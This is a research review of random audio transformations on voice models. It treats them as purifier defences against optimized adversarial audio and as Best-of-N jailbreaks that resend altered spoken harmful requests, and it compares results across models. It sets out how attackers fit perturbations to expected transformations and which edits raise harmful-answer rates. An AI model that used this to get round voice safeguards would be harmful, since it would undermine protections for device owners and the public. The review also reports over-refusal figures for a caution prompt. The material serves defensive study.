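# Random audio transformations as a defence for voice models and as a jailbreak attack on them

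## Voice models, spoken jailbreaks and the transformations in question

Random audio transformations are ordinary changes to a recording, such as a shift in speed, pitch or volume or an added background sound, with randomly chosen settings. Research on voice model safety studies them as both a defence and an attack. Defenders apply them to incoming audio because a random change can disrupt a signal finely tuned to mislead the model. Attackers apply them to a harmful request spoken in plain words, sending one altered version after another until the model answers.

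An audio-language model, or voice model, is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. One commercial example is GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents as a model for live conversation that can also operate other software while it talks. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer despite this training.

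### From sound wave to answer

A microphone produces a waveform, a long list of numbers (samples) that record air pressure at successive moments. Most voice models pass it through an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model, the three parts listed in the review *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025).

The open model in *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) is a typical case. Software converts the recording to 16,000 samples a second and cuts it into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds. It measures each slice's energy in 128 frequency bands, which are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing, and takes the logarithm. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The encoder, a neural network based on the speech recognizer Whisper, turns this picture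 into a sequence of vectors, each a list of numbers describing a short stretch of sound. The adapter converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The developers trained the language model on text alone before attaching the other parts. It produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The sequence gets much shorter before it reaches the language model. In the voice model of *FireRedAudio* (2026), the spectrogram has 100 columns a second, which the encoder reduces to 50 vectors a second and the adapter to 12.5. A four-second request therefore starts as 64,000 samples, becomes 400 columns and reaches the language model as 50 vectors, without any step having to transcribe the words.

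A cascaded system transcribes the speech first and gives the language model only the text, so the way a request sounds can affect the model only by causing transcription errors. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) describes a model with no pre-trained encoder and notes that Google removed the audio encoder from Gemma 4 12B in June 2026. Commercial designs are often secret. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), who introduced repeated random sampling as an attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, could not establish how GPT-4o processes audio, though their tests indicated that it checks the input for speech and responds poorly to other sounds. Separately from the model's own refusals, OpenAI runs classifiers that monitor live sessions and can halt a conversation.

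### Where refusal comes from, and why sound can change it

Voice models seem to learn to refuse mostly from text. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) examined three open models that gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of the spoken requests in a standard test set. They argue that the language model learned to refuse from text-based safety training, and that its refusals are fragile because nobody reinforced them with audio. They then trained the models further on harmless recordings while keeping the encoders fixed, and in the worst case harmful answers rose from under 5% to 87%. Since the encoder had not changed, the damage must have occurred in the parts of the model that come after it. This is consistent with refusals learned from text, although the experiment does not by itself show where they came from.

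Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured a "refusal margin", the logarithm of the odds that the model's first token opens a refusal ("I'm sorry") rather than a compliant answer ("Sure"). In the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin on spoken harmful requests was 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of refusing. They then found the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates harmful from harmless requests, and removed it at one place at a time. Removing it at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers cut the margin by 7.10, enough to eliminate the lean towards refusal, while removing it at the adapter cut the margin by 0.013. At layer 16, removing a direction computed from written requests alone cut the margin by 99% as much as removing the one computed from speech.

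The effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79 when the harmless comparison requests were phrased more naturally, so part of the earlier, larger figure reflects phrasing rather than harm. Foo and Lee also stress that they located what the margin depends on, which need not be where the model computes the refusal. In two of the other models, a similar drop in margin turned few or none of the refusals into harmful answers.

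Even if refusal depends on the language model, the sound of a request can matter because the language model receives only the adapter's vectors, which vary with the voice and the recording as well as the words. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) plotted the internal states of three voice models as they processed edited versions of the same harmful requests. At the encoder's output, the points in all three models grouped mainly by type of edit rather than by what the speaker asked. By layer 8 of Qwen2-Audio, the most robust of the three, the points grouped mainly by meaning, and by layer 31 the edited versions lay close to the originals. Two-dimensional plots like these can mislead, but they suggest that refusal behaviour learned from text may fail when an edited request is still represented differently from the original at the layers that matter for refusal.

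Studies disagree about how much this matters in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported only anecdotal evidence that poor audio quality, background noise and echoes weakened safety. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests almost as reliably in speech as in text, and that Gemini models refused more often when the request came as audio. *RedVox* (2026) found that models were most vulnerable in the speech setting, where they gave unsafe or controversial replies to between 10% and 44% of requests. In open models, attaching silence or noise to a written request raised that rate, by up to 20% for Voxtral. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of models and partly from *RedVox* counting controversial replies as well as unsafe ones. The silence result is the hardest to dismiss, because silence adds no words to the request.

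### What each transformation does to the waveform

Hughes and colleagues changed the speed, pitch and volume of audio and added background noise, music and speech. Many papers call these transformations "augmentations". A draw is one random choice of transformation settings.

Changing the speed of a recording makes it shorter or longer. At 1.5 times normal speed, a six-second request lasts four seconds. If software does this by playing the samples faster, the pitch rises too. Time-stretching methods keep the voice's pitch unchanged by overlapping short pieces of the waveform.

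A pitch shift multiplies every frequency by the same factor and leaves the duration unchanged. Its size is measured in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone and 1,200 to an octave. An octave up doubles the frequency, so a shift of c cents multiplies frequencies by 2^(c/1200). Raising a 200-hertz voice by one semitone takes it to about 212 hertz.

Changing the volume multiplies every sample by the same number. This adds a constant to every value in the log-mel spectrogram and leaves the pattern intact, unless the multiplier is too large. Audio files commonly store samples as whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. A large multiplier pushes the peaks past those limits, and the software then cuts them flat, which distorts the sound.

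Background sound is a second recording added to the first, sample by sample. It can be noise (such as running water or a siren), music or speech. Unlike noise and music, speech contains words, which can compete with the request.

The signal-to-noise ratio says how loud the voice is relative to the background. In decibels (dB) it is

SNR = 10 × log10(power of the voice ÷ power of the background).

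If the voice has 100 times the power of the background, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 × log10(100) = 20 dB. The ratio is 0 dB when the two have equal power and negative when the background is stronger. A higher ratio therefore means a quieter background relative to the voice.

The appendix of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes this scale in two contradictory ways. The passage that defines the transformations describes the noise as inaudible at the low end and dominant at the high end, which is backwards. A later passage on single transformations gives the correct direction. It also puts equal loudness at a ratio of 1, which is correct for a plain ratio and corresponds to 0 dB.

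These changes are all meant to preserve the words, and within limits they do. The benchmark *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) measured how well requests kept their meaning after various edits, and found a sharp drop when speech was slower than 0.6 times or faster than 1.2 times normal speed. Past such limits, a model may fail to refuse because it could not make out the request, in which case its answer is unlikely to help an attacker.

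### Two kinds of harmful input

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also reports its own experiments, separates attacks that optimize a signal against a model from attacks that apply standard audio processing. This distinction matters for nearly every question about random transformations.

An optimized perturbation is a signal d that an attacker computes and adds to a recording x to make a model as likely as possible to give a chosen answer. It is often too faint to notice. The usual method uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each audio sample would affect the answer, so it requires access to the model's internals or to a similar model. The attacker tunes d to one path through the spectrogram, encoder and adapter. If a defender first applies a random transformation T, the model receives T(x + d),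 an input for which the attacker may not have tuned d. This is the reasoning behind purifiers, which alter incoming audio to destroy adversarial signals while keeping the words.

A plain harmful request is a harmful request spoken aloud, with no d added. The harm lies in the words, which a purifier tries to preserve. A transformation can still change the model's answer by changing how the request sounds, but there is no reason in principle to expect it to make the model refuse rather than comply.

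### Three kinds of attacker

Some attackers hold an account and can send a recording, read the answer and send another version if the model refuses. Best-of-N sampling is an attack of this kind that tries up to N randomly transformed versions of a request and succeeds if any of them gets a harmful answer.

Other attackers have only one attempt, perhaps because the service suspends an account after one flagged request. For them, the relevant measure is the chance of success on one draw. If a safeguard only halts the conversation, attackers who can open a new session can try again.

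An attacker may also play a sound to somebody else's assistant, from a loudspeaker in the room or inside a video, in which case the victim is the device's owner. The attacker may never learn what the assistant answered. They may want it to take an action, which becomes more serious as voice models gain the ability to operate other software. Such an attacker can take time to prepare the sound on a copy of the model, but has little control over the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, all of which transform the sound before any defence does. There is less evidence about this kind of attack, and Feng and colleagues list physical over-the-air attacks among those they did not test.

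### The basic measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. When an attacker retries, a request counts as a success if any version of it succeeds, so the rate means little without the number of attempts. It also depends on how the answers are judged. Two of the papers above ignored answers of 50 words or fewer, but Hughes and colleagues then reviewed the flagged answers by hand and accepted relevant information even if incomplete, while Cheng and colleagues relied on an automatic classifier. Small differences in the rate between papers are therefore not very informative.

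A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate should be read alongside the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Across ten open voice models, Feng and colleagues found that a written instruction to be careful cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%. It also raised benign refusals from 17.1% to 46.1%, an increase that many services would not accept.

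At each step of its answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It can draw from these probabilities at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is, or it can always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding (temperature 0). Under greedy decoding, the same input nearly always gives the same answer. Hughes and colleagues still saw some variation in commercial services at temperature 0, which they attributed to rounding errors and to work being spread over many machines. Replay means sending exactly the same recording again. It gives an attacker a new chance if the model samples at random, but hardly any under greedy decoding unless something between the attacker and the model changes the recording.

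A random purifier changes a recording differently each time it is submitted. This is meant to disrupt a finely tuned signal, but it also gives anyone who replays a plain harmful request a new random version on each attempt, much like the versions a Best-of-N attacker creates on purpose. Can the same random change protect a model against the tuned signal and help an attacker who uses the plain request?

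## Random transformations as a defence against optimized audio

Whether a random transformation destroys an optimized perturbation depends largely on how the attacker computed it.

### Why a small change can break the signal

Suppose an attacker wants a model to give a particular answer to a two-second recording, which contains 32,000 samples at 16,000 samples a second. The attacker uses the model's gradient to change each sample slightly in the direction that makes that answer more likely, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

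For a small perturbation d, the gain in the logarithm of the answer's probability is roughly

g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the change to sample i and gᵢ is the gradient at that sample. Each product is tiny. But the attacker gives every dᵢ the same sign as its gᵢ, so all the products are positive, and 32,000 tiny gains add up to a large one.

A transformation moves the perturbation, so each dᵢ is now multiplied by the gradient at a different point in the sound. If the signs agree only by chance, about half the products are negative and most of the total cancels. With 32,000 products of equal size, the aligned sum is 32,000 units, while a sum with random signs is typically around √32,000, or 179 units. Real perturbations do not cancel this neatly, because neighbouring samples are related and the spectrogram discards some of the fine timing. Still, the arithmetic explains how a faint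 perturbation can have a large effect, and why it can lose that effect while it is still in the audio.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a comparison of optimized noise and random noise of similar strength. Each kind was added to 2,000 four-second clips of read speech, which the open model Qwen2-Audio then transcribed. The optimized noise was designed to disrupt transcription, not to get harmful answers. At the louder of two levels, the word error rate, measured against the model's own transcript of the clean clip, averaged 0.55 with optimized noise and 0.21 with random noise. At the quieter level, the figures were 0.28 and 0.21. Since random noise gave the same figure at both levels, much of that 0.21 probably comes from the model wording its transcripts differently from one run to the next.

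The usual transformations disturb the fit in different ways. A 1% increase in speed is hard to hear, but by the end of a four-second recording, sounds arrive about 630 samples early, which is 40 milliseconds or four columns of the spectrogram. Raising the pitch by a semitone moves a 1,000-hertz component of the perturbation to 1,059 hertz, about two of the 128 frequency bands higher. Background noise masks the perturbation. If the perturbation is 30 dB weaker than the voice and the added noise is 20 dB weaker, the noise has ten times the power of the perturbation but only a hundredth of the power of the speech. Changing the volume is the least promising transformation because, unless it causes clipping, it leaves the pattern in the spectrogram intact.

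Spoken words survive random transformations better than optimized audio does because they do not depend on exact sample values. A vowel can last well over a thousand samples, and people recognize it at different pitches and levels of background noise. Voice models train on recordings with much of this variety. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this training may be why single transformations had little effect on the models they tested.

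Optimized attacks on text models are fragile in the same way. In a common type, the attacker appends an optimized string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing a small percentage of those characters often cut the attack success rate by more than a factor of ten. SmoothLLM, the defence built on this finding, randomly alters several copies of each prompt and combines the model's answers.

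The argument holds only if two conditions are met. First, there must be settings at which the transformation makes the attack fail but the model still understands the speaker. Second, the attacker must not have optimized the perturbation against the same kind of transformation, because a perturbation fitted to thousands of transformed versions of an input no longer depends on any single version.

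### Which transformations defenders have tried

Transforming audio to defend against attacks predates voice models. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detected attacks on speech recognizers by transforming the audio and checking whether the transcript changed. *SpeechGuard* (Peri and colleagues, 2024) applied a simple version to language models that take speech, adding random noise to neutralize the attacker's perturbation.

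Feng and colleagues also list only added noise under purification in their 2026 survey, citing *SpeechGuard* and one later paper. They describe a separate, non-random approach in which the defender computes a perturbation designed to trigger the model's safety behaviour and adds it to selected frequency bands of the incoming audio.

The wider set of random changes to speed, pitch, volume, noise and music is better documented as an attack than as a defence. Three papers that tested other input changes against optimized audio covered only parts of it:

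- Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, a different work from the similarly named benchmark, tested two compression formats, AAC and MP3, and "Audio Turbulence", which means adding white Gaussian noise. Only the noise is random.
- Sadasivan and colleagues tested resampling, noise reduction and compression with the neural codec EnCodec, each at several fixed settings.
- Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, tested a band-pass filter, which removes frequencies outside a chosen range, along with a denoising algorithm, short silences cut into the audio, and re-recording from a loudspeaker. They describe the silences as falling at random or predefined intervals.

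None of the three tested volume, music or background speech as a purifier, and none applied several randomly chosen changes together. Only resampling could have changed speed and pitch, and only if the model read the resampled file at its usual rate, which Sadasivan and colleagues do not specify. The evidence is therefore more about input changes in general than about the random combination a defender might deploy.

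The attacks also had different goals, which affects how hard they are to stop. Sadasivan and colleagues used a single noise that makes Qwen2-Audio output the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", and counted a success only if those words appeared. Gupta and colleagues gave the open model SALMONN-7B optimized audio with typed harmful requests, and counted any toxic answer as a success. Their transformations changed only the audio, not the typed request. Chen and colleagues studied two kinds of attacker. The first controls the whole recording and wants a harmful answer. The second can only play a sound after another person has finished asking a question, and wants the model to answer that person with a fixed, rude refusal.

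### Compression

EnCodec gave the best protection in any of these tests. Sadasivan and colleagues tried each change on the original file and on a phone recording of it played through a laptop speaker. Each percentage is a share of ten answers generated with different random seeds.

| Change to the audio | Success, original file | Success, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
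| Sample rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25%, 50% or 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec is a neural network that compresses sound into codes and then reconstructs it. At low bit rates, it has to drop detail. At 24 kilobits per second, the setting that keeps the most detail, the attack on the original file worked half the time, as expected if the attack depends on that detail.

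However, these results are weak evidence about other perturbations, because all ten answers in each cell concern the same noise and the same two-word target. The attack audio also contained no speech, whereas a defender needs a codec that destroys a perturbation added to speech while preserving the speech. Sadasivan and colleagues did not measure how EnCodec affects ordinary requests.

Conventional compression did much worse. MP3 and AAC save space largely by discarding sounds that people would not hear, such as a faint tone next to a loud one, so they should damage perturbations hidden in those sounds. Chen and colleagues did not hide theirs this way, and list doing so as future work. Against each of AAC, MP3 and added noise, the attacker who controls the whole recording still succeeded more than 20% of the time on the higher of the paper's two success measures, and the attacker who speaks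 after the user succeeded more than 90% of the time on both.

The 90% may not reflect how purifiers perform in general. The target was a stock phrase, which is much easier to produce than detailed harmful instructions. The attacker also had no limit on how loud the perturbation could be, and quiet noise cannot mask a loud perturbation. Chen and colleagues also found that some of their carrier recordings worked without any perturbation, so a purifier had nothing to disrupt in those cases.

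### Adding noise and removing it

Of the three changes that Chen and colleagues tried, added noise most reduced the success of the attacker with full control, but much of that success remained. They suggest this is because a language model can give so many different answers that even a weakened perturbation can shift the outcome. *SPIRIT* (2025) tested defences on Qwen2-Audio and found that random noise and a denoising algorithm both did notably worse than activation patching, which overwrites part of the model's internal activity while it processes the request. Patching 5% of the activations in the language model stopped most attacks and preserved the quality of the answers.

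Noise removal tools target ordinary noise, so they may miss an optimized perturbation, which need not resemble hiss. Sadasivan and colleagues used spectral gating, which estimates a noise level for each frequency and suppresses whatever falls below it. The attack still worked 100% of the time at every partial setting, and at full strength it worked on the original file in seven answers out of ten.

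Gupta and colleagues got a more mixed result from denoising. It lowered the average success rate across nine versions of their attack from 30.0% to 20.6%, but the effect varied widely. Success dropped from 40% to about 12% for one perturbation and rose from 25% to 30% for another. That rise amounts to only three of the 60 or so requests in their test set and may be chance, but a defender could hardly rely on a filter that leaves some attacks intact.

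Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that a purifier may be unable to reduce an attack's success rate to zero. They chose requests that SALMONN refused when there was no attack, but the model gave toxic answers to 8% of them when they were accompanied by unoptimized random noise. Some of the toxic answers that remain after purification may therefore be reactions to strange audio in general, and a purifier that adds noise could itself cause some of them.

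### Speed, filters and gaps

Resampling should stop the attack if changes in timing break the alignment, but it did so only when the change was large. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, the original file still worked at 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal sample rate and failed at 0.6 and 1.4. If those factors translate into changes of speed, some of the settings that stopped the attack would also damage speech, since 0.4 and 1.4 lie outside the limits that the *Audio Jailbreak* benchmark found for intelligible requests. The range in which the attack fails but speech stays intelligible could therefore be narrow.

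This noise was hard to disrupt because Sadasivan and colleagues had computed it to work through a loudspeaker and a microphone, fitting it to random time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands. It evidently withstood moderate resampling too, although they had not fitted it to that. A perturbation computed for a single clean file might well have failed sooner.

Filtering did not help in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. Removing frequencies outside a chosen range changed the perturbations' average success rate from 30.0% to 31.5%, and raised one perturbation's rate from 33% to 50%. The filter was meant to remove signals at frequencies people hear poorly, but most of the perturbations were not confined to those frequencies. Cutting short silences into the audio lowered the average to 22.8%, with effects on individual perturbations ranging from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise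 of 5.

### Several changes together

Playing a sound through the air and recording it again changes it in many ways. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, the room adds echoes and noise, and the microphone adds its own distortions. Gupta and colleagues found that this reduced the perturbations' success more than any of the software changes did. Average success fell from 30.0% to 12.8%. All nine perturbations became less successful, and the most successful of them, which was too faint to hear, fell from 57% to about 13%.

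The phone recordings in the table suggest the same conclusion. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time after recording alone, and after resampling alone by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2, but never after both. With full noise reduction, it similarly succeeded 70% of the time on the original file and never on the recording. Each change seems to have used up some of the perturbation's tolerance until too little was left. This is the best available evidence for combining transformations, as a random bundle would, but it comes from only one noise, and the test combined the changes incidentally, not as a designed purifier.

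A room is also a poor model for a purifier in one respect, because its acoustics don't have to keep speech usable for the language model, whereas a defender must apply the same changes to every harmless request. None of the three papers reports how its input changes affected refusals of harmless requests or the quality of answers to ordinary spoken questions. *SPIRIT* did measure answer quality, and the purifiers also did worse on that measure than changes inside the model.

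### Why the results disagree

The test results range from complete protection to none. Part of the spread must come from the transformations, since EnCodec rebuilds the sound from a few codes while a band-pass filter leaves most of it unchanged. The attackers' goals probably matter as much. To make a model output "Hey Qwen", a perturbation has to steer it to one short sequence, and a small error ruins the attempt. A jailbreak is less demanding because the harmful request already specifies the content. The perturbation only has to switch the model from refusing to answering, and many different answers count as success.

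If that is right, the nearly perfect EnCodec figures apply more to an attacker trying to issue one exact command to somebody else's assistant than to a user trying to get a harmful answer. These figures are encouraging for voice assistants that operate other software, where a hidden command is a serious risk. The results from Chen and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, who found partial and unreliable protection, are more relevant to jailbreaks.

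### The adaptive attacker

The main objection to all purifiers is that an attacker who knows about the defence can design the perturbation around it. Without a purifier, the attacker looks for the d that maximizes

p(answer | x + d).

Against a purifier that draws a transformation T at random, the attacker instead maximizes the average

E[p(answer | T(x + d))],

where E means the average over the transformations that the defender might draw. The attacker can estimate it by drawing transformations too. They do not need to guess which one the defender will pick for a given recording, only roughly what range it will come from. Randomness on its own therefore does not defeat this attacker. It makes the search harder, because a single d now has to work for many versions of the input.

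Research on attacks played through the air shows that attackers can find audio that survives changes to the sound by simulating those changes during the search. Sadasivan and colleagues found that, after being played through a speaker and recorded, a noise computed with all of their simulated changes worked every time, while one computed without any never worked. Shifts in time also defeated perturbations unless the computation had included them. Chen and colleagues got similar results by simulating echoes. They tested the open model Qwen-Audio in a real room, playing their sound after a user's question. The sound always failed when computed without echoes. With echoes included, it succeeded 100% of the time in one arrangement of loudspeakers and 70% in another.

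In all three papers, the researchers tested defences without recomputing the attack against them, so the earlier figures describe an attacker who did not know about the defence. This is the most favourable case for the defender, and several of the defences failed even then. In their preprint, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) wrote that simple changes to the input could counter the attacks in real-world conditions. In the conference version, they wrote more cautiously that such changes can do so "partially". In both versions, they warn that attackers could probably adapt even to EnCodec, because it is a neural network that anyone can download and an attacker could run it as part of computing the attack.

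Defenders can reply that a purifier is worth having even if it can be broken, because it makes attacks harder. The attacker has to evaluate many altered copies at each step instead of one, has to find out or guess what the defender does, and may have to accept a louder perturbation or a lower success rate. Recordings that other people optimized against the undefended model may stop working. Chen and colleagues prepared their attack for echoes, but when they moved the loudspeaker from one metre to three metres from the microphone, success across eight open models still fell from at least 94% to between 30% and 70% on the higher measure.

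The strength of this reply depends on how often the attacker has to do the extra computation. Chen and colleagues computed single perturbations on several requests at once and then applied them to other requests. On Qwen-Audio these still succeeded at least 73% of the time. An attacker with a reusable perturbation needs to do the extra computation only once. Computing a perturbation on several recordings may also make it somewhat robust to transformations without any extra work. Gupta and colleagues tested two such perturbations, and silences, filtering and denoising did not reduce the success of either. However, re-recording weakened both, and two cases are not many.

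Access to the model is a more serious obstacle. Computing the perturbations requires the model's internals or a close substitute, and perturbations often transfer poorly to other models. Chen and colleagues computed attacks on seven other open models and tried them on Qwen2-Audio, where the attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, an attacker with full control of the recording never succeeded, even without a purifier, while an attacker who plays a sound after the user speaks succeeded 13% to 34% of the time. A purifier is therefore most useful to operators of open models and to people whose assistants could pick up someone else's sound. When the user of a closed model wants a harmful answer, optimized audio may not be the main threat.

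### Plain requests and repeated attempts

It would be easier for that user to speak the request plainly and keep trying. Chen et al., Sadasivan et al. and Gupta et al. all tested purifiers on optimized audio, but none of them sent a plain harmful request through a purifier many times. Feng et al. tested repeated random sampling against a classifier that screens incoming audio and a written instruction to be careful, but neither defence alters the sound.

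Purification is meant to break a fragile signal in the audio, so the reasoning behind it does not apply to a plain request, which has no such signal. Most of the settings in these tests were also fixed, so the tests do not cover what happens when a random purifier gives an attacker a new version of the request on every replay. Whether that matters depends on how often a changed version of a plain request gets an answer when the original did not.

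## What a single transformation does to refusals

A purifier alters every recording that reaches the model, including plain harmful requests. Its side effect on those requests is the transformation's average effect:

average effect = success rate on transformed requests − success rate on the original recordings.

If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 requests, and to 13 of the same 100 after someone raises the pitch, the average effect of that pitch shift is +3 percentage points. For a purifier that picks its settings at random, the average also includes the different settings it might pick.

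The +3 is a net figure, so it could mean that three refusals turned into harmful answers, or that eight did while five harmful answers turned into refusals.

### One change at a time

Hughes and colleagues tried random combinations only after finding that single transformations achieved little. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had speech software read them in one American female voice. They then varied speed, pitch, volume, echo and three kinds of background sound, one at a time and over wide ranges. The models they tested included Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3.

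The largest gain on any model was about 5 percentage points, or eight extra harmful answers out of 159. That probably overstates the effect, because it is the highest of many noisy results.

Changing the speed had the clearest effect. Attacks on every model almost always failed once the recording played at more than three times normal speed, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the speech being hard to understand. Below that speed, Gemini Flash and DiVA gave harmful answers somewhat more often when the speech was moderately fast, and Gemini Pro did so when it was slow.

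Echo had little effect, and changes in pitch and volume showed no clear trend apart from isolated spikes, mostly in DiVA. Noise and music had the most effect when they were quieter than the voice. Background speech rarely raised attack success, perhaps because the extra words confused the model about what the speaker wanted.

A defender might apply several changes together, so the effect of a fixed combination matters too. Hughes and colleagues drew 480 random combinations and applied each to every request. No combination got harmful answers to more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini Flash or Gemini Pro. When the researchers searched for one combination that would work on many requests, the best they found reached 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro.

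Changing the speaker's tone does not seem to affect refusals much either. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared harmful requests made in writing, in plain synthetic speech and in an authoritative tone of voice. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 5% of the written requests and 6% of each spoken set, and no model in the test reached 10%.

### The same edit on nine models

These results come from a few models, most of which refused nearly everything to begin with. Cheng and colleagues tested more models, including some that refuse much less, and found far larger effects.

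Their benchmark contains 2,497 openly harmful questions and 2,203 that are harmful only by implication, all read by Google's speech software. They made 20 edited versions of each recording and collected one answer per version. A purifier is unlikely to use some of these edits, such as imitating a celebrity's voice, so the table covers the ones closest to what a defender might use. Its results are for the openly harmful questions. GPT-4o-Audio was expensive to run, so its row uses a sample of 262 questions.

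| Model | Success rate, no edit | Half speed | 1.5 times speed | Pitch (four shifts) | Background noise (three kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +2.8 | −2.6 | −3.1 to +1.5 | −0.2 to +0.8 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −0.8 | +0.2 | −13.6 to −0.3 | −6.5 to −0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −4.4 | +1.1 | −5.1 to −2.6 | −7.7 to −4.6 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +13.3 | +14.3 (doubtful) | +1.0 to +8.8 | +7.0 to +20.3 |
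| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +16.8 | −22.9 | +6.0 to +24.1 | +22.3 to +28.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +2.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 to +4.4 | +0.2 to +4.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 to +1.5 | −2.2 to +1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.6 | −2.2 | −0.3 to +7.9 | −4.3 to +1.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0 to +1.2 | 0 to +0.8 |

The size and direction of a transformation's effect vary from model to model. Slowing the speech to half speed raised the attack success rate by 16.8 percentage points on SALMONN-13B and lowered it by 4.4 points on Qwen2-Audio. Speeding the speech up lowered the rate by 22.9 points on SALMONN-13B and barely changed it on most of the other models. Every kind of noise made SALMONN-13B much less safe but led Qwen2-Audio to give fewer harmful answers.

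The changes were mostly smaller on the implied-harm questions. On SALMONN-13B, for instance, machine noise added 9.2 points for these questions, compared with 28.6 for the openly harmful ones.

Many of the small entries may be due to chance, since two runs with about 2,500 questions and a success rate near 15% can easily differ by a point or two. In the GPT-4o-Audio row, 0.7% is two questions out of 262, and the largest change is an increase of four questions. No edit of any kind raised that model's rate by as much as 1.7 points on either set of questions. Its rate also had almost no room to fall, so the lack of negative entries in its row is weak evidence that edits tend to make it less safe.

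The figure for SALMONN-7B at 1.5 times speed may be a misprint. The same edit lowered that model's success on implied-harm questions by 4.2 points, whereas its other large changes were in the same direction on both question sets. The larger SALMONN model's success also fell sharply at this speed. If the true value is −14.3, the two SALMONN models behave alike.

The paper gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 dB, which would mean that the noise had a thousand times the power of the voice. BLSP's success rate moved by less than a percentage point under all three kinds of noise, which is hard to believe if the noise was that loud. Cheng and colleagues probably meant that the noise was 30 dB quieter than the voice. If so, faint noise nearly doubled SALMONN-13B's success rate, from 31.3% to 59.9%.

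The judging adds some uncertainty. Three volunteers checked answers to the unedited recordings and rated up to 4.5 points more of them harmful than the automatic classifier had. This error would cancel out of the average effect if it were the same for edited recordings, but the volunteers did not check those.

### Refusing less often, or understanding less

The attack success rate can fall because the model refuses more often, or because it mishears the request and talks about something else. Only refusal is a safety gain. A purifier that works by making speech unintelligible will make harmless requests unintelligible too.

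Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and gives 30 harmful answers, 60 refusals and 10 irrelevant or useless answers. After the audio is edited, it gives 20 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 30 irrelevant or useless ones. The attack success rate has fallen from 30% to 20%, although the model also refuses less often. A researcher who counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success would instead see the rate rise from 40% to 50%, and would take the edit for an attack rather than a defence.

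*Audio Jailbreak* shows something close to this in real data. An optimization program chose the type and strength of the edits, rather than applying them at random, to make each model's reply as unlike a refusal as possible within limits meant to preserve the meaning. The researchers made the recordings by converting 1,495 written jailbreak prompts to speech, so these were not plain requests. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, and separately had GPT-4o rate whether it violated a usage policy and how relevant it was.

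Success by the refusal-phrase measure rose on all five models, from 23.5% to 31.4% for GPT-4o and from 61.1% to 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models refused less, but their replies became less relevant on all five. Policy violations also fell on all five, from 35.0% to 24.9% for GPT-4o. The replies were not clearly less harmful, though. GPT-4o also scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the average score rose on four of the five models, by between 0.01 and 0.35 points.

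The drop in policy violations should be read with caution because the rates before and after editing may come from different sets of prompts. The violation rates given for the unedited recordings are identical to the paper's averages for its full benchmark, but the other figures for those recordings are not. The relevance scores do not have this problem. They fell modestly, by between 0.12 and 0.41 on a five-point scale, which suggests that the models still understood most of the edited speech.

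Cheng and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it was long and their classifier judged it harmful. The increases they report are therefore fairly convincing, since a model that has misheard a question is unlikely to write a long harmful answer to it. The decreases are harder to interpret, because refusals, short replies and irrelevant replies all count as failures.

The largest upward pitch shift, for example, cut the attack success rate against SpeechGPT from 14.1% to 0.5%. In *Audio Jailbreak*, which used different prompts, only about one in twenty SpeechGPT replies contained a refusal phrase, the lowest share of any model tested. Since SpeechGPT refused so rarely there, the higher pitch more likely kept it from recognising the words than made it refuse nearly everything.

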